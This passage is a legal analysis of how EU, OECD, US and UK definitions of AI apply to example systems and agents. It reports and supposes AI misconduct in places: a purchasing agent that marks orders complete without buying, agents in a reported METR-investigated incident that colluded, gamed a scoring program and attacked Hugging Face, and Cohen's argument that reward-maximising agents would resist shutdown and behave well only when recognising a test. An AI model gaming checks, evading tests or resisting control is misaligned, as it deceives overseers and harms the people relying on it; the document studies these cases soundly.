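Minimax is a search method. Paragraph 39 of the guidelines lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based AI techniques, which do not need to learn from data. Yet paragraph 48 excludes the minimax chess program, apparently because it applies predefined rules and does not learn from data. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report finds it unclear why the absence of learning should exclude the program when paragraph 39 accepts other rule-based approaches.

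The contradiction extends to the OECD's definition, which the EU copied. The OECD's example of symbolic AI is the chess computer Deep Blue, which also used minimax search with a heuristic evaluation function. The EU therefore probably excludes a design that the OECD counts as AI.

The drafting history suggests that the two paragraphs conflict because the Commission kept an old list and added exclusions to reassure the people it had consulted, seemingly without checking one against the other. Paragraph 39 repeats the Council's 2022 recital on logic-based approaches almost word for word, and that recital was meant to include search. A more complicated explanation reconciles the paragraphs by treating a deep search as reasoning and a shallow one as mere calculation. Data Protection Report reads the guidelines roughly this way, as covering complex rules but not basic ones, regardless of who wrote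 the rules. This reading depends on a degree of complexity that the guidelines do not specify.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) finds that the guidelines conflict with the Act. According to Recital 12, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so any system that infers goes beyond basic data processing. Yet the guidelines describe systems that infer without going beyond it. Both statements can be true only if there are two grades of inference, and neither Article 3(1) nor the recital mentions such a distinction.

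ICCL also calls it "bizarre" to consider how long a method has been in use. Such a test would indeed exclude too much. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, and MYCIN, a well-known example, dates from the 1970s. If long use counted against a technique, language models would also eventually fall outside the definition. ICCL published its criticism in February 2025, soon after the guidelines first appeared, but the version the Commission adopted in July kept the passages ICCL had criticised.

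### Logistic regression and credit scores

These contradictions have mattered most for logistic regression, a statistical method that banks often use to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The bank uses records of past loans to fit a weight to each fact about the borrower, such as income or missed payments. For a new applicant, it multiplies each fact by its weight and adds the results to get a total $z$. The estimated probability of default is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Council's 2022 text counted the method as machine learning because the weights come from the data, even though people choose which facts to include.

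Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Data Protection Report takes this to suggest that regression itself could fall outside the Act. That would exempt many tools for scoring consumer credit and underwriting life and health insurance, which the Act would otherwise treat as high-risk. ICCL reads the paragraph more narrowly, as excluding tools that merely speed up an optimisation. On this reading, models that evaluate people for credit or public benefits remain within the Act under paragraph 45, because they involve adjusting a decision-making model.

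ICCL has the better argument. Paragraph 42, read closely, excludes aids to regression but does not mention banks that use regression to judge their customers. Regression also learns from data how to achieve an objective, which is how recital 12 describes machine learning. Legislators who put credit scoring on the high-risk list can hardly have meant to leave out one of the most common ways of doing it. Still, a bank that wants to avoid the high-risk rules now has an official document to cite. Banks may not need to cite it for many existing models, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before those rules apply, unless somebody substantially changes them.

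The exclusions have a reasonable purpose. A trained model that gives the same answers as an established formula, only faster, adds little new risk, and regulating it but not the formula would penalise efficiency. This reasoning fits the weather example well, because the learned component feeds a physics model that scientists already use and understand. Data Protection Report offers another possible justification, that the Act aims at new technologies whose risks are not yet fully understood. That is less convincing for credit, where the danger of unfair scoring is already familiar and is a reason to regulate.

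In *EU*, its commentary on the guidelines, the law firm Linklaters doubts that the uncertainty matters much in practice. It describes the Act's obligations as "inch wide; mile deep" and says the few uses they cover will often need technology that is clearly AI. For everything else, it calls the question "largely academic". This is true of most software, including most agents, but not of credit scoring, where a simple technique is good enough for a use that the Act regulates heavily. Some planning systems are in the same position as credit scoring.

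### The planner

The planner can find the cheapest route by a standard procedure. It records the lowest known cost of reaching each junction, extends the cheapest unfinished path by one road, updates the record, and repeats until the cheapest path left to extend ends at the destination.

Recital 12 supports arguments both for and against covering the planner. The planner runs on rules defined only by people, which is a reason to exclude it. But it also infers the route from a map with a weight on every road, and such a map is a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved". Paragraph 39 resolves the conflict in favour of coverage by naming search and optimisation. The OECD would agree, since it lists planning algorithms among the systems whose developers encode an objective directly.

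The exclusion for simple prediction does not apply, because the route planner forecasts nothing. The exclusion for basic data processing does not fit well, because it covers operations that involve no reasoning, such as sorting a table, and comparing chains of roads looks more like reasoning than that. The optimisation exclusion fits better. Read strictly, it covers only software that assists an optimiser, and the planner is the optimiser itself. But it would be strange to exclude a learned shortcut for route-finding and include the decades-old method it speeds up, especially when the Commission treats long use as a sign of basic data processing.

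The heuristics exclusion concerns approximate solutions, so it does not cover a planner that finds the exact cheapest route to one destination. Suppose the company upgrades the software to plan a van's round of 40 stops. The stops can be ordered in more than $10^{47}$ ways, too many to compare one by one, so many such programs use rules of thumb to find a good round that may not be the best. The upgraded planner fits the exclusion better than the simple one did, although it solves a harder problem and its choices are harder for a dispatcher to check.

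An authority that follows the guidelines would probably exclude both versions from the definition, by analogy with the chess program. A court that started from recital 12 could well include them. This makes no difference for parcels, because delivery routing is not a high-risk use. But the Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that dispatch emergency services, so if a city used the same search to choose which ambulance to send, the city's legal position would depend on whether the search counts as AI.

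The planner would be easier to classify if the company added a language model so that dispatchers could type requests in plain language. According to Data Protection Report, systems that combine optimisation with other techniques are unlikely to qualify for the exclusion. The whole product would then be an AI system, even though the same search still chose every route.

### The controller

The case for classing the controller as AI is much stronger. It learned by reinforcement learning, which the guidelines count as machine learning, and learning before release is enough. Without the guidelines' list of exclusions, it would clearly meet the definition.

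However, paragraph 44 excludes the satellite network on which the controller is modelled. In that network, machine learning helps to allocate power and bandwidth with "similar performance to established methods in the field". The controller's operator would say that this also describes its product.

The reasons in paragraph 45 fit the controller less well. They concern automatic adjustments that make a calculation more efficient, but the controller does not adjust itself in service. Its only adjustments happened in training, which changed the policy that decides which region gets bandwidth. That policy is a decision-making model in the ordinary sense. It is unclear whether training adjusted it "in an intelligent way", but the guidelines treat other products of reinforcement learning, such as a robot arm that learned to grasp objects, as AI systems.

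What the controller learned should therefore matter more than the industry it works in. If its allocations closely match those of the optimisation software it replaced and it only computes them faster, the case for exclusion is sound, because the controller makes no new kind of decision. But it might instead have learned in training to meet a larger share of total demand by neglecting a remote region that is expensive to serve. The engineers rewarded the total and may never have considered that region. The controller would then be pursuing its objective in a way that nobody chose, and it would be inaccurate to call the result an improvement in computational performance.

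The second controller should count as an AI system and the first probably should not, although the two may differ only in their parameters. To tell them apart, an authority would have to compare each controller's allocations with those of an established method, region by region. The guidelines do not call for that comparison, and the operator has little reason to volunteer it. The operator also has a reason to understate the controller's performance, because the guidelines refer to "similar performance" and a controller that clearly outperformed the older methods would be harder to exclude.

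For ordinary broadband, the classification again brings few duties. It could matter more if the controller were a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, a use the Council added to the high-risk list in the same 2022 text that deleted Annex I. The operator could then cite paragraph 44 to argue that its controller is not an AI system and therefore cannot be high-risk.

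## Whose objectives count: human-defined, explicit and implicit goals

One of American federal law's definitions of AI requires people to have set the system's goal, a condition the EU's definition lacks, though federal law has no list of techniques and no exclusion for optimisation. Congress enacted the definition on 1 January 2021, and it appears in the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter of the U.S. Code (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)). Under this definition, a system counts as AI if it is machine-based and can influence a real or virtual environment by predicting, recommending or deciding something "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The wording comes almost verbatim from the OECD's 2019 definition. The OECD removed "human-defined" in November 2023, but Congress has kept it.

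The statute also has a sentence, missing from the OECD text, that describes AI systems as using inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and work out options from the models. The refund script makes decisions for a goal that the shop set, but it never builds a model, so this sentence probably excludes it. The assistant agent fits much better because its language model came from automated analysis of text and it uses the model to choose between flights.

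### Why the OECD removed the words

The OECD described the change as a factual correction. People program some objectives into a system directly. Others are implicit, either because they underlie rules that people wrote or because the system can learn new objectives. The OECD gives the example of a self-driving car with rules for obeying traffic law, whose implicit objective is to protect lives. Another example is ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback, which favours the answers people prefer.

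The official memorandum that followed, as the OECD summarises it, sorts objectives into four kinds, which can overlap.

An objective is explicit and human-defined if the developer encodes it directly, usually as a quantity to maximise or minimise. A game-playing program may maximise a score for winning, and the planner minimises the cost of a route. The OECD also includes reinforcement learning in this category, so the controller's explicit objective is the share of customers' demand that it meets.

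An objective can be implicit in rules. A driving system may contain the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop" without stating anywhere in its code that the purpose is to avoid accidents. The refund script also has an implicit objective, something like paying honest customers quickly without risking large sums. Ordinary software therefore has objectives too, so only the inference requirement in the OECD's definition can exclude it.

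An objective can also be implicit in training data. The OECD gives the example of a language model trained to imitate how people write, and notes that the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data". A model trained largely on sales correspondence, for instance, might steer conversations towards a purchase even though no engineer wrote that goal.

An objective may not be fully known in advance. Some recommender systems start with a rough estimate of what a user likes and refine it from the user's reactions. The developer sets the goal of pleasing the user, and the user's behaviour gradually determines what that means.

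The phrase "human-defined" is hardest to apply to objectives that come from training data. The designer of a traffic rule had the safety goal in mind, and the users of a recommender supply its goal, if unknowingly. But the people whose text was used to train a language model were writing letters and articles, not defining an objective for a machine.

Specialists disagree about whether the OECD improved its definition. In the handbook by Adams and colleagues, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell calls the new phrase unclear. In machine learning, an objective function is a mathematical expression that a developer normally writes out in full, so it is hard to see what an implicit one would be. Mitchell's best guess is that an implicit objective is a step the system works out for itself. A robot told to make a sandwich, for example, might adopt the objectives of getting bread out of the refrigerator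 and cutting it. But a person still asked for the sandwich, and Mitchell objects that the revision removes people from the definition and gives AI a "mystique".

The ambiguity is real, because cutting the bread is a means to a stated goal, while the objectives in the OECD's examples were never stated. But it has little effect on what the definition covers, since every objective is either explicit or implicit and the phrase includes both. By dropping "human-defined", the revision removed a reminder that people are responsible for what they build, which changed the definition's emphasis more than its scope.

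Two other contributors to Adams and colleagues' handbook think the old wording had become inaccurate. Christine Custis cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which AI models guide another model's training according to principles that people wrote. Principles are more abstract than objectives, so people may define the principles and leave the objectives to machines. Nathan Walker writes that agents are increasingly designed to "define their own intentions", which the federal text does not account for. He would amend it to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". That would keep people in the definition, but a court would have to decide how indirect their contribution could be.

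### The argument that some agents fall outside

Walker's criticism implies that the federal definition might miss an agent that pursues goals of its own.

1. Section 9401(3) covers a system only if people defined the objectives it is working towards.
2. People have defined an objective only if somebody chose it or stated it.
3. Some agents work towards objectives that nobody chose or stated.
4. Those agents are therefore not "artificial intelligence" under section 9401(3), at least while they do so.

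The result would be perverse, since the definition would stop covering an agent just as people lost control of it. Still, the argument has some support in the text. "Human-defined" should exclude something, and "given" suggests that somebody sets the objectives before the system starts work.

One reply is that agents have no objectives of their own, because a person gave them the task. Nobody tells the assistant agent to compare two airports near Lisbon, but it does so to get the customer there by Thursday. Most of what agents do unprompted is like this, as when Mitchell's robot cuts the bread, and it seems natural to say that the person who set the task also set, in outline, whatever it requires.

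This works less well for sub-goals that an agent learned in training. Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent on thousands of simulated orders and rewards it whenever a checking program marks an order complete. The developer wants the parts to arrive, but the agent may learn to get orders marked complete, which in training nearly always coincided with the parts arriving. If it later gains access to the records and can mark orders complete itself, it may do so without buying anything, and its sub-goal would then defeat the task that a person gave it.

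Since the developer chose the reward, the mark would also be a human-defined objective if the agent had learned to pursue exactly what the developer rewarded. But training only reinforces behaviour that scored well, and several different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. The agent might have learned to finish quickly, or to satisfy whichever program checks its work, and the developer chose neither of these goals.

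Another reply is to read "defined" more broadly. According to the OECD, the setting of an AI system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began its development, even when the objectives are implicit. If that link is enough to make the objectives human-defined, every system people have built qualifies, including the purchasing agent.

Reading "human-defined" as "traceable to a human" is a weak interpretation of the statute, however. A company's founder has not defined every sales target that its managers adopt twenty years later, though each target can be traced to the founding. The OECD's own position also counts against this reading. An engineer who does not know what objectives are in the data can hardly have defined them, and if the two phrases meant the same thing, the OECD would have had little reason to delete "human-defined". The OECD's remark makes more sense as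 a point about responsibility, which it says "ultimately rests with humans".

The best reply depends on the word "can". The statute describes a system that *can* make decisions for objectives that people give it, and a system keeps that capacity while doing something else. A taxi can still carry passengers when its driver takes it to the beach alone. Likewise, an agent that accepts tasks from people and can carry them out still meets the definition while it pursues some other goal. This reply is an objection to the first premise, and it is more practical than the others because nobody has to establish which goal the agent was actually pursuing.

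A definition that refers only to human-defined objectives does not, on its wording, cover a system that cannot work towards any goal set by people. A sub-goal learned in training could in principle become so dominant that the agent pursued it whatever task it received. Its decisions would then be "for" its own objectives alone. An operator who argued this in court would have to say that it was running a product it could not direct, which would be a dangerous admission in any case about harm. The definition has the same gap for a narrow program whose only goal came from another machine. A court could still appeal to the statute's purpose to cover these systems, as far as American canons of interpretation allow.

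### Agents that left their assigned task

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a case of agents departing from their tasks. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had received problems that were accidentally impossible to solve, and they began looking for ways to make the scoring program pass them anyway. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of the assigned task.

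The OECD and EU wording still applied. The European Commission describes implicit objectives as goals that "may be deduced from the behaviour" of a system, and the agents' behaviour strongly indicated a goal of getting round the scoring.

The federal wording very probably continued to apply as well. People had set the problems, and these agents were able to make decisions to solve them. Some problems had no solution, but section 9401(3) requires decisions made for an objective, not success in reaching it. Most of the agents arguably never left the human-defined objective, since they were trying to pass the test they had been set. That is harder to argue for the agents METR found joining experiments that could have made them fail their own problem. They did so to gather information for the group, and no person had given the group a goal. The argument from capacity covers these agents too,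 because they could still have worked on the problems they were given.

The incident also shows how hard it can be to discover an agent's objective. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, relying on OpenAI's first account, said the break-in aimed to steal solutions to the test. METR's investigators later spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. There were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked rather than obtaining the answers.

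If coverage depended on the objective an agent was actually pursuing, an official would have needed an investigation of that size to know whether the statute applied. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and to study what "motives" lay behind the worst of them and how training and deployment produced those motives. The findings would help prevent further incidents, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a law covers the agents, because they would arrive months late and mostly from the company concerned.

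### Objective and intended purpose in EU law

The AI Act can leave open who set a system's objective partly because it covers the provider's intentions under a separate term, "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, and recital 12 notes that the system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

The European Commission uses a company's virtual assistant to illustrate the difference between a system's objective and its intended purpose. The assistant's objective is internal to its operation and might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks, which could require documents of a particular length and questions within the department's field. Whether the assistant serves that purpose also depends on things outside it,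 such as the instructions for use and how the company fits it into its customer service.

Separating a system's objective from its intended purpose makes it harder for providers to avoid their duties under the Act. A provider can state the purpose before selling the system but may not know the objective, since the Commission accepts that implicit objectives can arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. If the provider's duties depended on the objective, it could claim not to know it, and if the definition of an AI system depended on the purpose, it could escape the Act by describing its product differently. Under the Act, an agent whose objective conflicts with its purpose is still an AI system, and the purpose helps determine the duties attached to it.

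Suppose the manufacturer's negotiating agent is meant to get fair prices from reliable suppliers, but it has learned in training to get the lowest quoted price, so it starts choosing suppliers that quote low and add charges later. Its objective now differs from its intended purpose, and the provider may never have noticed, but its status under Article 3(1) does not change.

The federal statute uses only the word "objectives" and does not define it. If the word means roughly what the EU calls intended purpose, the goal that people have in mind for a system, nearly every agent has human-defined objectives and the argument for excluding some of them fails. If it means the goal internal to the system, "human-defined" excludes the negotiating agent's learned goal, and the government would have to rely on the agent's capacity to pursue other objectives to argue that the statute covers it. The first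 meaning fits better with "given", since people give a system its task but usually not the goals that emerge inside it.

### Which federal texts use which definition

Section 9401(3) applies to only one chapter, which sets up federal offices, advisory committees and research institutes, so by itself it puts no duties on the makers of agents. Its wording matters more because other texts use it, including President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, as reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code. Walker counts six such orders by the two presidents between 2023 and 2025. S. 3952, a Senate bill in the current U.S. Congress, also uses the wording.

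Biden's order made it easy to avoid the argument about objectives. It used the statutory definition of "AI" and, as the U.S. Code records, defined an "AI system" as any software or other tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI". An agent would have counted as an AI system if just one component, such as its language model, met the statutory definition, whatever goal the agent as a whole pursued. Trump revoked the order in 2025.

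Some federal texts still use the definition from the 2018 defence act, which does not specify who sets the objectives. Adams and colleagues' handbook identifies two such texts, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and Memorandum M-25-21. In the memorandum, issued in April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to manage their use of AI. Walker regards both texts' references to the 2018 definition as incorrect. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Aspen Digital's Defining Technologies of Our Time* says that several agencies make the same mistake, but does not name them.

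The 2018 text can fairly be called "outdated", but not "incorrect". Congress chose it for the 2022 act when the newer definition was already law, so an agency has some reason to keep using it. It even has an advantage for agents, because an agency that applies OMB's memorandum to a purchasing agent never has to ask whether a person defined the agent's goals.

The September 2026 name change did not alter the legal definition. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, agencies must use "super intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. For its own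 purposes, the order uses the definition in section 9401(3), so the new term covers the same systems as the old one.

Companies that develop AI generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In a federal letter, however, the word can now refer to a spam filter. Giella found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI".

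The order may still lead to a change in the law. Dickey notes that it gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to existing references to AI. Whoever drafts the definition will have to decide whether to keep the phrase "human-defined". The argument about agents that set their own goals will continue under the new name if the phrase stays.

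### The self-editing agent

Of the six test systems, the self-editing agent is the most likely to end up with goals that nobody gave it, because it rewrites its own instructions. This does not affect whether it meets the OECD and EU definitions, because the company gave it an explicit objective, better test results, and any objective it adds will be either explicit or implicit. The European Commission's guidelines leave a small gap by describing explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes, since a goal the agent writes into its own instructions is explicit but does not come from the developer. The gap should not matter, because Article 3(1) contains no such limit. The rewriting itself does not affect whether the agent meets the Act's definition either, because adaptiveness is optional.

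The federal wording also applies at the start. The company's engineers chose the tests, and the agent examines code and scores and uses its language model to work out what to change. Suppose the agent, after a few weeks, adds an instruction to its own prompt to cut the cost of training runs, because cheaper runs allow more experiments. This is a sub-goal of the company's objective, so the engineers' original task is enough to cover it.

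Suppose the agent reaches full marks on the engineers' tests and writes harder ones to replace them. "Better test results" then means better results on whatever the agent's own tests measure, and it is hard to say that a person defined the objective. But the engineers could still give the agent different tests, and it would work on those. It therefore keeps the capacity that the statute describes, and the definition continues to cover it.

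The agent's successors are a harder case. If the agent trains a general language model that follows typed instructions, people can set goals for the new model, regardless of who chose its training goals. But the agent might also train a small program that only selects data for the next training run, using a scoring rule the agent wrote. The OECD's memorandum recognizes that some systems set objectives for others. People can't give the small program another task, and no person defined the one it has. Section 9401(3) covers the program by itself only if tracing its goal back to the company is enough, whereas the EU's definition clearly covers it.

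The case for coverage is stronger if the engineers read the scoring rule and approve it, since people arguably define a goal when they knowingly adopt it. The case is weaker if they never look at the rule, so coverage under the federal definition would be least certain for the programs that people had checked least.

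## Definitions by goal pursuit: rational agents and long-term planners

Section 9401(3) makes coverage depend on who set a system's goal. The defence act of 2018, whose definition some later federal texts still use, has a clause covering any system "designed to act rationally", whoever chose its goals. British rules on company takeovers also refer to an objective, and in 2024 five researchers proposed a ban on developing certain agents because of how they pursue goals. Such definitions seem well suited to agents, since people buy agents to pursue goals for them, but it is hard to tell a system that pursues a goal from one that merely produces a useful result.

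### The five limbs of section 238(g)

Under section 238(g) of the defence act, something counts as artificial intelligence if it fits any one of five descriptions, which lawyers call limbs:

1. a system that works "under varying and unpredictable circumstances" with little human supervision, or one that learns from experience and improves with data;
2. a system, in software, hardware or another form, that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning or physical action;
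3. a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a neural network;
4. a set of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task, such as machine learning;
5. a system "designed to act rationally".

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), Congress wrote this definition for section 238 alone and told the Secretary of Defense to produce another by August 2019. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) called the wording broad and thought Congress meant it to cover both narrow AI and artificial general intelligence.

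The words about unpredictable circumstances are especially broad. A thermostat works unsupervised in changeable weather, and the refund script handles claims that nobody can foresee, so both literally qualify. A court might hesitate to call a thermostat intelligent, but it would have to base that judgment on something other than those words.

A system has to meet only one limb, so one that fails the rationality test will often qualify under another. The fifth limb matters more as a model for other laws, since it is the one that defines AI by the pursuit of goals. Congress may leave it unchanged. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), offered in June, would keep all five limbs and add a separate definition of artificial general intelligence. That definition concerns performance at or above human expert level in many fields, including "model autonomy" and "self-improvement",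 and does not mention goals.

### The textbook's rational agent

The fifth limb of section 238(g) closely follows Russell and Norvig's textbook, which the OECD's definition also draws on. The textbook sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or action, and by whether the standard is human performance or rationality. Section 238(g) has one limb for systems that think or act like humans and another, the fifth, for systems that act rationally. The fifth limb's examples also use the textbook's vocabulary. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reprints them as an "intelligent software agent or embodied robot that achieves goals" by several listed methods.

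Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, quotes the standard definition of an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" and acting on it. A rational agent, in the textbook's sense, chooses the action that it expects to score best on some measure of performance, given what it has perceived and any knowledge its designers built in:

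$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[M\mid a,e]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $e$ is the evidence so far and $M$ is the score. Rationality therefore depends on expectations, so if the assistant agent books the best available flight, it acts rationally even if the airline later cancels the flight. The statute's phrase "achieves goals" is stricter. Taken alone, it would exclude an agent that usually fails, a fault that Schuett found in similar wording. But the phrase is part of an example introduced by "including", so an unsuccessful agent can still qualify under the statute's general words.

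A thermostat with a target of 20 degrees also satisfies the formula, because it has two actions and always picks the one that brings the room closer to 20. This is not a problem for the textbook, which treats agency as a way of analysing systems and notes that even a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent, though doing so would explain little. A statute needs a clearer boundary, and the best one available is the list of methods in the fifth limb: perception, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, decision-making and acting. A thermostat does not plan, reason or learn, so it probably falls outside the definition. A court could hardly require all seven methods, though, because that would also exclude a robot that never communicates.

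The planner fits the fifth limb better. Finding a route between two cities is one of the textbook's standard examples of an agent solving a problem, and the planner compares alternative routes before choosing one. The objection that it only recommends a route and the driver acts seems weak, since returning a route is the only action the company built it to take. The fifth limb therefore probably covers the planner, although the European Commission's guidelines would probably exclude it.

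### Goals that nobody designed

The words "designed to" are hard to apply when a system's goal-seeking emerged in training. This is less of a problem for most agents than it seems, because rationality concerns how a system chooses its means, whatever its ends. The fifth limb covers the purchasing agent that learned to get orders marked complete instead of buying the parts, because its developer designed it to choose effective actions and it does so, though for a goal the developer never wanted.

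The language model that picked up a sales goal from its training text is a harder case. Its developer trained it only to continue text, so if "designed" refers to what the developer intended, nobody designed this model to act rationally. An official could reply that training is a method of design because it keeps whatever scores well, but the training here rewarded accurate prediction and had nothing to do with sales. Section 238(g) still covers the model because its third limb includes neural networks by name, but a law whose only test was goal-seeking design would not cover it.

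Such a law could refer to a system's training instead of its design. A LessWrong contributor discussing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a dangerous agent becomes more likely if training rewards outcomes, if those outcomes lie further in the future, and if the system and the world affect each other in a tighter loop. In an extreme case, a developer might reward a system based on a company's stock price over several years. Developers choose these settings and can keep records of them, so a regulator could check them without knowing what the developer intended or what goals the system has.

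### The "specific objective" in British investment law

The UK government's regulations, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), define AI to identify companies whose sale the buyer must report to the government. Completing such a purchase without approval is a criminal offence, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Key outcomes of the government's response*. AI is one of 17 sensitive sectors. The definition covers technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data by processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. The device or software must do all three "with a view to achieving a specific objective".

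It is unclear whether the last phrase refers to an objective the programmer has in mind or one that the device's decisions serve. The first reading covers almost all software, because programmers nearly always have some objective in mind. The second excludes little more, since even the refund script serves the objective of paying valid claims cheaply. Even a general assistant that accepts any task has a "specific" objective once the user types a task.

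The regulations narrow their coverage mainly by purpose. A company is covered only if it researches AI, or develops or produces things that use it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. The travel company fits none of them. The company with the self-editing agent also appears to fall outside them, because research into better AI is not on the list. A buyer could therefore acquire that company without reporting the deal under the AI heading, unless its research also served one of the three purposes.

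The UK government has proposed to change both parts. Nathdwarawala (2025), in *Navigating the proposed NSIA reforms*, quotes a draft definition of an AI system that can "infer how to generate" outputs with a view to "an explicit or implicit objective". This is close to the OECD's wording and no longer requires the objective to be specific. The government's consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026), describes a proposal to add the development of systems that create or improve AI capabilities, which would fit the self-editing agent well. After complaints about breadth, the government decided to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and exclude most that only use them. The changes still depended on secondary legislation in late September, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

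A broad definition is less burdensome here than it would be in a law that banned products, because most buyers in scope only have to file a form and wait for clearance. RUSI reports that officials called in 4.4% of the notified deals they reviewed in 2025–26 for further scrutiny and cleared the rest.

### The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

Being in scope would matter far more under *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a proposal published in *Science* in 2024 by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell (also a co-author of the textbook). The proposal concerns "long-term planning agents". In an interview with Cohen for the Center for AI Policy, the host read out the definition of such an agent as an algorithm "designed to produce plans" that prefers one plan to another if it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long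 time horizon".

Cohen's central example is an agent that a developer trains by reinforcement learning to collect reward over a long period. A sufficiently advanced agent would be very good at securing reward. People might switch it off or change what it receives reward for, so an agent that truly maximised its expected reward would try to remove their power to do so, if it had the chance. Cohen admits that this summary is not quite careful enough and refers to an earlier paper that states the argument's assumptions. The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally under uncertainty, and cannot rule out that tampering with the source of its reward would bring it more reward. It also assumes that the agent would not lose too much reward by experimenting with tampering, and that a successful takeover is possible.

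The argument applies to agents that maximise reward, but training may produce an agent with a different goal, like the purchasing agent. This only partly weakens the argument, because an agent with almost any goal that takes years to reach has some reason to avoid being switched off before then. However, the outcome then depends on what the agent learned, which nobody can determine from the reward alone.

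Cohen thinks that testing before release, the usual remedy for a risky product, fails for agents able to escape human control, because a realistic test would have to give them the opportunity to escape. A simulated opportunity works only until an agent recognises the simulation and behaves well in order to pass. Simulated tests could succeed for years on weaker agents without showing how the first agent to recognise the simulation would behave outside it. The proposal therefore bans development, instead of requiring a test, until researchers can verify that such agents are safe.

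To set the ban's capability threshold, regulators would first list abilities that indicate an agent could escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the resources and training needed to produce those abilities. Under the proposal, as Osogami quotes it, a system counts as "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities", even if nobody has shown that it has them. In the interview, Cohen accepted the amount of computation used in training as a "crude" stand-in for capability. He put the safe limit at 10 to the power of twenty-something operations, or perhaps thirty-something.

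The threshold matters because the definition alone covers a lot of harmless software. A water company might use an exact search to decide which pipes to replace over the next 30 years at the lowest total cost. That program is a long-term planning agent because it produces plans and prefers the one that best serves a goal over decades, but it threatens nobody. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a ban would certainly stop some safe systems that meet the definition. Better research could reduce the number of safe systems banned, but he thinks the rule should not wait for it.

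Cohen would exempt systems that essentially only imitate people, because he expects them to stay close to what people would do, no matter how well they imitate. In September 2024 he described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and said their strength came from imitating human text. That exemption has become less useful. Osogami describes models that developers optimise specifically for reasoning and that can plan sequences of actions towards a stated goal.

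### Replies to the proposal

Osogami agrees about the danger but objects to the threshold. An agent can gain much of its ability after training by using computation on each task, for instance to search through thousands of possible sequences of steps. An agent trained below the threshold could therefore plan far better than its training computation suggests. Computation during use is also hard to regulate, because agents can store results for later and several can work on one problem in parallel. An agent may even retrain its model on a good procedure it has worked out, which removes the distinction between training and use.

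Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow $T$, and extend the limit again as evidence accumulates. Agents can count their own actions, so nobody has to measure the state of the world or work out what the agent is trying to do. But an "action" has no natural size. The assistant agent might fill in a form with twenty small actions or with a single call to a program that does all twenty, so its developer could stay within the limit by making each action larger. The rule also needs a definition of "agent", because otherwise the limit would apply to the refund script and stop it halfway through the night.

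*Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops the other half of the proposal, which is what to build instead. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations without acting in it to please people or pursue ideals. The definition of a long-term planning agent would presumably not cover it. But if a company wrote a program that repeatedly asked such a system which plan would work best and then carried out those plans, the combination could meet the definition.

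### Detecting goal pursuit from outside

An official applying any of these definitions may be able to observe only a system's behaviour. If a company replaced the planner with a table listing the best route for every pair of addresses, the two systems would produce the same routes under ordinary conditions, even though the planner searches for the best route and the table only looks it up.

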